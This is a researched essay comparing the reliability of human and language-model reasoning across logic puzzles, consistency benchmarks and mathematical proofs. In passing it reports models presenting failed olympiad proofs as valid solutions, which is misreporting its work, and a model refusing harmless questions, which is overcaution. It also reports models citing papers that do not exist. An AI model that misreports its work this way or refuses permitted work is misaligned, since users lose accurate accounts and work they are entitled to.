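*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 4 and 33% chose A alone. Some students turned over the 7, found an A on the back, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to turn it. Training helps, but doesn't make people reliable. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which fewer than half of the mathematics students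 and academic mathematicians solved a similar version of the task.

People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose the cards represent people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. But some other realistic rules have not improved people's performance.

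Later experiments suggested that people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, even when the rule contains a "not". *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit matching bias. It is a simpler explanation than Wason's, which was that people look for cards that could confirm the rule. If the rule is changed to "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other", someone who matches will still choose A and 4. That answer is now correct, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the new rule, but the person has reasoned no better than before.

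Some researchers object that people don't interpret "if" as classical logic does, so their answers may be correct under their own interpretation. One common alternative is "if and only if", but then any of the four cards could break the rule, so people should turn over all of them, and few do.

### Believable conclusions

A different kind of error appears when people already have an opinion about the conclusion. Take these two premises:

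- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be, but this is hard to believe. It is obviously true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four arguments of this kind, each inside a short prose passage. They told the students to assume everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how many accepted each kind of conclusion.

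| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Their overall accuracy, about 59%, is a poor estimate for either case.

The sample was small, but the effect is well established. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports the same effect in 157 people, who were also slower when logic and belief conflicted.

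Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations for belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they find the conclusion hard to believe, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The table fits the first explanation, because validity made no difference to how often the students accepted believable conclusions but made a large difference for unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues found only a slight belief bias when the students' explanations showed that they had reasoned from the premises to the conclusion.

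### Models on the same problems

To test whether models make these errors too, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and several models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups were nearly always right on very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. On syllogisms, both were much more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

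On the selection task, people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall, and a cash bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The larger models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

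Models may have copied these biases from human text, or they may have learned them for the same reason people do, which is that conclusions that fit what one knows about the world are usually true. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, its result weakens the argument that sensitivity to content shows models aren't reasoning, since the same argument would apply to people.

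Studies of older models found many other failures. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of 24 models was only about 70% accurate on questions such as whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner compared leading models from December 2023 and August 2024 on chains of simple deductions and concluded that progress had stalled. That conclusion soon became outdated, as companies began training models to reason at length.

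Abe and colleagues gave the selection task to newer open models, including some with this training. They used 80 rules about duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. An answer counted as right only if the model chose exactly the two necessary cards.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
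|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 18% | 13% |

Usually fewer than 10% of people solve the arbitrary version, so even the weakest model in the table did at least as well. The comparison is rough, because the researchers didn't test people on the same 160 problems, and the models' training text probably contained many explanations of Wason's puzzle. But the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones in the table.

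The models' errors only partly resemble human ones. Most people leave out the card that could expose a violation, like the 7 in Wason's version, which can let a false rule pass. With arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose that card 95% of the time and always chose the card corresponding to A. Its most common mistake was turning over extra cards, which only wastes effort. Those cards were more often ones the rule did not mention, which is the opposite of matching bias.

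Several other studies found differences between people and models:

- *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that models were good at judging an argument's formal structure but struggled to judge whether its conclusion was plausible. People tend to have the opposite difficulty.
- *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people in a live competition. With extended reasoning, the models matched or beat people at drawing inferences from uncertain evidence, but not at sampling it.
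- *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did as well as people on simple "if" sentences but much worse when the right answer depended on what a speaker would mean in context.

Confirmation bias in models also persists in some settings. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a belief when they receive evidence against it, and found a significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking reduced the bias. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, warn that when developers reduce a bias in one context, it often returns in another, so a high score on the selection task is limited evidence about other problems.

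### The dispute over long puzzles

The problems above take only a few steps. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested models on puzzles whose solutions researchers can make as long as they like. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take at least 31 moves and 10 disks take at least 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

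Models that reasoned at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably carry out exact procedures and reasoned inconsistently across puzzles.

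Alex Lawsen replied within days in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus and later described as a joke, but which raised two serious objections. The first was that the models had to write out every move and would run out of space. The second was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, each of several actors has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross. The Apple researchers had scored models as failing when they didn't solve these cases.

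The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but the token limit explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi results. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require but not the 8,191 that 13 require, and the models were already failing with fewer disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in 11 moves, although it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time.

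Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones, so they could state a general solution without listing all 32,767 moves. But this is weak evidence that they worked out the solution themselves, since the program appears in many textbooks.

Later tests supported parts of both positions. In "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking", Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which eased the space problem, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Those large puzzles are easier than they look because, with a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, as many times as necessary. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

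"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors", published by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system prompts a language model for one move at a time and chooses each move by a vote among several answers. The model followed a strategy that the researchers supplied. The result shows that a system can carry out a very long procedure reliably even if its model sometimes makes mistakes.

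The Apple study did not test people. To solve the puzzle with ten disks under the same conditions, a person would have to write out 1,023 moves without handling any disks, and a single uncorrected mistake would mean failure. At five seconds a move, this would take almost an hour and a half. Errors compound for people too, so even someone who got each move right 99.9% of the time would usually fail. Most people would probably do badly, and many would give up early.

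We wouldn't conclude that these people couldn't reason. Many could explain why the puzzle has a solution for any number of disks: you move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. The test of long move lists mainly measures whether someone can carry out a procedure without error, which is a different ability from understanding it. That ability still matters, because a user who relies on a long unchecked calculation needs every step to be right.

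### Average accuracy and consistency

A model can also reason correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026) recounts a conversation in which ChatGPT changed its verdict on a simple argument from yes to no and back to yes, without any new relevant information. A single conversation with a persistent questioner doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

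In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer close variants of the same question. Their test has 136 groups of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants that may change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture. The tasks include counting objects, following a pointer and reordering a string of letters. The researchers asked each model every question six times to estimate its average accuracy on a single try and its all-correct rate, which is the probability that it would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each.

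The best five of the 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their all-correct rates averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy came with large differences in consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the all-correct rate. Some of that gap arose because Opus refused to answer harmless questions, and refusals counted as failures.

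About 73% of the wrong answers, across all 18 models, were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting partly hidden objects, so they are little evidence about logic. On groups of questions without pictures, the nine best models had all-correct rates between 83% and 97%. In 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though a detail had changed. This is much like belief bias, because familiar content overrides what the question states.

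Kelly and colleagues also tested people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator and answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly. This overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three of four people solved. On the 315 questions before this selection, people answered 80.3% correctly. The selection also put models at a disadvantage, since every question was one that at least one model in a trial group had answered incorrectly. The results therefore don't show how often people or models would err on ordinary easy questions.

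People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. They did relatively well on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the hardest tasks for models. The final test has only eight logical deduction questions, too few to measure precisely how reliable models are at this task.

Nobody measured a human all-correct rate, because each person answered an original question only once. The closest figure is the share of the 315 questions that all four people solved, which was 50.5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the question, that share would have been about 42%. Human errors therefore also concentrate on certain questions, but the figure doesn't measure how often one person would change their answer on a second try.

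### Why repeated tries may add little assurance

Whether asking a model the same question several times is a useful check on its answer depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. Unusually detailed figures on this are available for a system called Sequent-Prover.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use Z3, a conventional program that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. To test the argument about cigarettes, for example, a model would write the two premises in Z3's language and add "all cigarettes are addictive", the opposite of the conclusion. Z3 would find that the three statements can't all be true, so the conclusion follows. For the invalid conclusion, the model would instead add "all addictive things are cigarettes", and Z3 would find a situation in which all three statements are true.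 The model also has to check that the premises are consistent, because any conclusion would pass if they contradicted each other.

The researchers sampled many attempts by another model and kept those that reached the right answer and used Z3 meaningfully. They then trained the small models to imitate these attempts and prefer them to worse ones. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, answered 7,254 problems four times each. Its accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right all four times rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

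If errors had been independent and equally likely on every problem, the all-correct rates would have been 0.856⁴, or about 54%, before training and 0.97⁴, or about 89%, afterward. The actual rates were higher. This sounds like good news, but it means that the errors were concentrated on fewer problems. The results before training show how strongly:

| Right answers out of four | Problems expected with independent errors | Actual problems |
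|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 215 |
| One to three | 3,356 | 2,379 |
| Four | 3,895 | 4,660 |

A model that was right 85.6% of the time missed 215 of these problems on all four tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have missed only about three. On a separate set of 180 problems, the untrained model was right 65.7% of the time, but it failed to solve 9% of them even with sixteen tries. With independent errors, sixteen tries would have produced at least one right answer to practically every problem.

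Agreement among repeated answers can be misleading, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, then when four answers to a question agree, they are right 99.98% of the time. Now suppose instead that the model always gives the wrong answer to 8% of questions, and that its remaining errors are independent and spread evenly over the others. Its accuracy is still 90%, but when four answers agree, they are right only 91% of the time, barely more often than a single answer.

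GPT-6.2 Astra's results in "Humanity's First Exam" come close to this extreme. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, with a 97.9% chance that at least one of four tries was right and a 97.5% chance that all four were. So almost all of its failures were on questions it failed every time, and repeating a question would reveal very few of them. Weaker models changed their answers more often, so repetition would reveal more of their errors.

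Rewording the question may be a better check. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models failed one version of a question, it usually got the other three right every time. The model evidently could solve the problem, but something about that version caused the error. Here too, different models often made the same mistakes, and in one group of questions 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

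Training can also remove errors that persist when a model retries a problem. After training, Sequent-Prover's smallest model solved about 96% of the 215 problems at least once in four tries. However, of the problems it had previously answered correctly every time, it now failed at least one of four tries on 3.5%. A new version of a model can therefore be more reliable overall but less reliable on a problem that a user has already tested.

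The high averages also depend on the choice of problems. Only 14.5% of the 7,254 problems were hard reasoning problems. On five hard sets that Ganguly and colleagues kept out of training, the same trained model was right 60.3% of the time and had an all-correct rate of 43.9%. If its errors were independent, the all-correct rate would have been 13%. Like Lean, Z3 can't check whether a formal problem is the intended one, so if the model leaves out a premise or reverses the question in the same way on every try, Z3 will confirm the same wrong answer.

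## How reliable models and people are in mathematical proof

Unlike a logic puzzle, a new theorem has no answer key, so any record of how often models or people get proofs right depends on who or what checked the proofs. Since early 2025, human graders, expert readers and software such as Lean have checked models' proofs.

### From olympiad problems to open questions

In "Proof or Bluff?" (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, when its solutions were unlikely to be in any training data. Human judges with olympiad experience marked the written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%, although some of them did well in contests that require only a numerical answer. The judges found steps that didn't follow and general claims that the models had checked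 only for small cases. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models consistently presented their failed proofs as solutions.

The International Mathematical Olympiad took place four months later. Liu recounts that an experimental OpenAI model, working within the contest's time limits, wrote proofs in ordinary language for five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. About one contestant in nine won gold in 2025, and 35 was the lowest score that earned it. One point less would have meant silver, so it matters who graded the proofs. DeepMind's result was officially certified, while former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs. In the grading study described earlier, two experts gave the same grade to only 58% of olympiad solutions.

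DeepMind's next system, Aletheia, generates proofs, checks them and revises them. *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, published by The Decoder, reports that Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 hard olympiad-style problems, compared with its predecessor's 65.7% in July 2025. On harder, doctoral-level problems, it answered less than 60% of the time.

Scores fell again at first on research problems. In February 2026, in a project called First Proof, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from their current research and challenged AI systems to prove them. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged about five proofs by OpenAI's internal model to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Aletheia also attempted 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tony Feng and colleagues at DeepMind had experts grade 200 of its proposed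 solutions, which had already passed the system's own check. The experts found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

### How people checked the research results of 2026

Some of the year's discoveries were easy to check because the results could be tested directly. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. Liu reports that in August, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Claude, found such grids in all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. A short program can check the smallest, which has 668 rows, by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, without anyone having to trust the model or the mathematicians.

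The same was true of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about functions built from polynomials. Roughly, the claim is that if such a function scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it never sends two different points to the same place. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. Checking it requires calculating one determinant and comparing the function's values at different points. Mathematicians confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

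A general theorem usually has no certificate this short. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May, nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Expert review works well for one striking result, but experts have little time for it and can make mistakes.

OpenAI supplied both a paper and a formal proof for the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can distinguish systems in which almost all constraints can be satisfied together from systems in which almost none can. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result first among the company's results in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson, in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), reports that the proof has a version in Lean.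 He also quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, relied on Lean almost entirely. The hypothesis locates the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these determine how regularly the primes are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so there was no conventional paper for a referee to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof on four grounds:

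- The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Nobody had to rely on a definition that the AI had written.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical exported files.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. The exported file contains no code that could run and interfere with the check.

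On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) published a log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and its five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. One unfinished draft is weak evidence about human mathematicians in general, but the case shows how much the form of a proof affects the speed of checking. A day was enough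 to establish that 17 million lines of Lean were correct, while months of expert reading had not established whether 940 pages of prose were.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Famous successes don't show how often a model is wrong, because most failures go unreported. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is more informative. It contained 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 families of related results. Liu reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that each result took an average of three hours of work.

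*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that roughly 42% of the main results had Lean code. The company warned that some of the others "could have issues". Friedman objected that people were calling the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had any chance to check the solutions.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised fourteen papers within days, according to Liu. In mid-November Xena still counted three retractions and noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the papers with Lean code.

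The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, or about 0.7% of those without Lean code. The actual share of papers with errors is at least this high and could be much higher, because withdrawals count only errors that somebody has found, that OpenAI has accepted, and that its researchers couldn't quickly repair. If experts have carefully read 40 of the papers without Lean code and found these three, the best estimate of the error rate for that group is 7.5%. If they have read all of them equally carefully, it is 0.7%. Nobody has published how many of the papers have had a careful reader.

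The number of withdrawals also depends on how many papers rely on the same work. The three papers were withdrawn because of one mistake, and if ten other papers had used the same construction, that mistake would have led to thirteen withdrawals.

OSVerify's more careful review of 11 of the preprints, described earlier, found far more mistakes, with a significant one in every paper, but no wrong main conclusion. The error rate among these 11 is therefore 100% or 0%, depending on what counts as an error. If they had been a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 76% of all 722 preprints contain a significant mistake, and with the same confidence that at most 24% have a wrong main conclusion. But Liu and his colleagues chose which cases to report, so the true figures could be quite different.

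The release also doesn't measure how often the model produces a correct proof when asked for one. The model produced only about one family of results for every eleven problems attempted, and OpenAI decided what to publish. If a company publishes only its most convincing proofs, those proofs can have a low error rate even if the model is poor. A cautious mathematician's publication record can likewise contain few errors while leaving out many failed attempts.

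### Errors that survived in human mathematics

Published human proofs have been through a similar selection, and some still contain errors. Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem is a good example because most of it was right. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors. Kempe supposed that the rest of the map already had a four-coloring and tried to free a color for this last country. If its neighbors used all four colors, he chose one neighbor, say a red one, and swapped red and green throughout the connected block of red and green countries containing it. When this block doesn't include a green neighbor of the last country, the swap makes red available.

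This method can always handle a country with four neighbors. For a country with five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each would work alone, but the first can change the blocks of color that the second depends on. Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which the procedure fails. He used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colors are always enough, and Appel and Haken were the first to prove that four are. Because the theorem is true, using it would never have led to a contradiction that exposed the bad proof.

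Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two errors in his own work in a 2014 essay, "The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations". One was in a paper he had written with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the paper's main theorem was false, but couldn't identify where the proof went wrong. Voevodsky was sure until 2013 that the theorem was right.

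The other error was in a paper from the early 1990s on which much of Voevodsky's later research depended. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the mistake. While lecturing on it in 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for the applications. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The experience frightened him, and he spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

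Such stories show that errors can last for decades, but not how common errors are. No study has checked the proofs in a large random sample of mathematics papers. The closest thing to an estimate comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, described earlier. It found that seven of 50 papers published since 2020 stated a theorem that was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

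One of these theorems gives an upper limit for a positive quantity as a multiple of the logarithm of a whole number. When that number is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the theorem implies that a positive quantity is at most 0. Its authors clearly meant the number to be at least 2, and any specialist would have understood this.

By October 2, 2026, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored. The other ten had no accepted proof yet, which isn't evidence that they are false. So at most ten theorems could be wrong as their authors intended them, and quite possibly none is. The Lean proofs don't necessarily confirm the published arguments, because a formal proof can take a different route to the same theorem.

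The 50 papers aren't typical of mathematics either. The researchers read all 207 papers that the journal published in the period, excluding retractions and corrections, and began with those whose main theorems were easiest to state in Lean. Papers in fields that Lean's library barely covers, such as symplectic geometry, are mostly missing. An ordinary journal might also have weaker referees, or easier papers that contain fewer mistakes.

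*To Err Is Human* (2025), a much larger study, used an AI reviewer to look for mistakes in a neighboring subject, machine learning. The reviewer examined 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading outlets and flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes in each. Mathematical mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations, made up 54% of these, or about 2.5 per paper. The papers had all passed human referees. But the AI reviewer can raise false alarms and miss real mistakes, and a wrong formula in a machine learning paper may not affect its experiments.

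### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released translations of a far larger collection of human mathematics. Its model Gemini 4 translated about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science into nearly 240,000 Lean files, according to the Chinese news report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (新智元, 2026). The collection lists a key result as refuted for 1,109 of the papers, about 4%.

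Gemini tried to prove each translated statement. When it couldn't, it sometimes looked for a counterexample, and Lean checked any it found. A flag is therefore very good evidence that the formal statement is false, but much weaker evidence that the paper is wrong, since Gemini also wrote the formal statement. The website for Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* says that people still need to check whether the statements are faithful to the papers. The news report adds that AI agents had reviewed the translations but that nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

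The simplest explanation for a false flag is a mistranslation. If a paper's theorem is about whole numbers above 2 and the translation omits "above 2", Lean may accept a counterexample at 1, which doesn't refute the paper's theorem. Such mistakes are common even in careful work. The Annals study mentions another public collection of 3,604 formal statements, whose maintainers have accepted 511 corrections for mistranslation. That is about 14 for every 100 statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. Not every mistranslation makes a true theorem false, but at this rate mistranslation alone could account for a flag rate of 4%.

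An unstated convention can have the same effect. An author who writes x/x = 1 normally assumes that x isn't 0. In Lean's library, dividing anything by 0 gives 0, so a literal translation is false when x = 0. The conventions in research papers can be much harder to recover. The researchers in the Annals study found that authors in some fields don't specify which definition of a "solution" to an equation they are using, because specialists can tell from the context. The researchers sometimes had to ask the authors what they had meant.

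Some flags do point to real mistakes. One paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a measure of error always reaches its minimum. Gemini produced a counterexample, a function that approaches 0 without reaching it, as 1/x does when x grows. The missing condition affected several theorems. Gemini added it and proved the corrected versions, and DeepMind's notes describe the gap as repairable.

The flags also miss errors in proofs of true statements. The computer scientist Noam Zeilberger reported that DeepMind's translation of a 2018 paper of his had turned up a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. He agreed that his argument was unsound and said that the error was obvious in hindsight. He suspected that the referees had read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. A true lemma has no counterexamples, so searching for them would not reveal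 a mistake like this one or Kempe's.

For these reasons, the true share of papers with errors could be higher or lower than 4%. Experts could get a useful estimate by checking a random sample of perhaps 200 flagged papers and 200 unflagged ones for real mistakes. DeepMind's collection makes that study much easier than it would have been a year earlier.

### Different kinds of error

Human and model proofs contain many of the same errors, but some do much more harm than others. The mildest are gaps that the author or an expert reader can fill. These include the omissions in the Annals papers and most of the known mistakes in model proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the model retried all 26 proofs in which experts had confirmed an error, and none of the new proofs contained one, according to the study's classification. This doesn't help a user who has only the first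 version unless someone notices that it needs repair.

A false lemma is more serious because other people may build on it. People used Voevodsky's lemma for years. The construction with OpenAI's sign error affected two other papers before anyone outside the company had read them. Models can now write a series of dependent papers in days, so an early mistake can spread through the series before any outsider reads it. But OpenAI had all its manuscripts in one place and withdrew its three papers within 24 hours, while it is much harder to trace every use of a human lemma through 20 years of journals.

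Models have also often cited papers that don't exist. The Decoder reports that web search greatly reduced this problem in Aletheia, but that the system sometimes cited a real paper for something it doesn't contain instead. This error is harder to catch, because the reader has to find the paper and understand it, while a quick search is enough to expose an invented title.

People sometimes misreport theorems, though they rarely invent papers. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a theorem that neuroscientists often cite about algorithms that learn from rewards. The version they usually repeat is false because it omits the condition that certain quantities stay within fixed bounds, without which the learning process can diverge. A proof that cites this version could be correct in every other respect.

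A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong thing. In the experts' review of Aletheia's Erdős solutions, this happened in 50 of the 63 technically correct cases. The people who wrote down the problems are partly to blame, because a short informal question often has a literal reading with an easy answer that no mathematician would care about. The same problem occurs with formal proofs. Richard DeMillo's post *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (Number 10, 2026) discusses Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems. News coverage in early December put the number solved at 2,616. DeMillo points out that thousands of the machine-accepted proofs need further review, and that reviewers have already found that many address the wrong question.

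Models probably prove the wrong statement more often than people do, but nobody has counted these errors in both. A mathematician who has spent two years on a conjecture knows why the question matters, so they are unlikely to prove a different one by accident. Lean rules out false lemmas in a complete formal proof, since every lemma needs its own proof. It also exposes a missing reference as a missing proof or an extra axiom. But it does not check whether the statement proved is the one intended. As more model proofs come with Lean code, wrong statements will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

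### What a fair comparison would need

OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of its papers, DeepMind flagged 4% of human papers, and 14% of the Annals papers stated something false. These figures count different things, so they don't show that models are ten or thirty times more reliable than people. The first counts withdrawals, the second counts formal statements that a model refuted, and the third counts missing assumptions that specialists would mostly supply without thinking.

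A fair comparison would match OpenAI's manuscripts, which were preprints, with human preprints rather than with articles that referees have accepted. Researchers would have to draw both samples at random, and each proof's difficulty would matter as much as its author. One way to control for difficulty is to give people and models the same problems. First Proof came close, but its organizers already had proofs of all ten lemmas when they chose them, so people had a perfect record before the test began. A fair test would need problems that neither side had solved, the same time limit for both, and a record of every attempt, including the ones that ended in "I don't know".

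They would also have to decide in advance what counts as an error and report trivial omissions separately from false lemmas and wrong conclusions. The same reviewers should read all the proofs without knowing who wrote them, and spend the same amount of time on each. Hiding who wrote a proof may be hard, because its style can reveal that a model wrote it.

Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a set of proofs, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The method assumes that each reviewer misses errors independently of the other. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, as different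 models often do, the estimate is too low.

The samples would have to be large, too. If 2% of one group's proofs and 4% of the other's contain a serious error, a study needs about 1,100 proofs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two experts review each proof and each takes a day, the reviewing would take about 4,400 working days, or some 20 years for one person.

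Lean could reduce this work, but counting how many translated proofs pass would not be enough, because a model may repair a proof while translating it. Bastounis and colleagues also gave a model a correct proof about symmetric matrices and asked for the same argument in Lean, and it returned a different correct proof that left out a step. A study using such translations would have to record every place where the formal argument differs from the written one and have a person decide whether the original was wrong there.

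## How reliable models and people are in writing code

Anyone can run a program and see what it does, whereas a new proof needs a reader or a checker. One wrong output shows that a program is wrong, but correct outputs show only that it works on the inputs tested. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Programmers therefore test a small sample and hope that the program works equally well on the rest.

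### A function that passes its tests and is wrong

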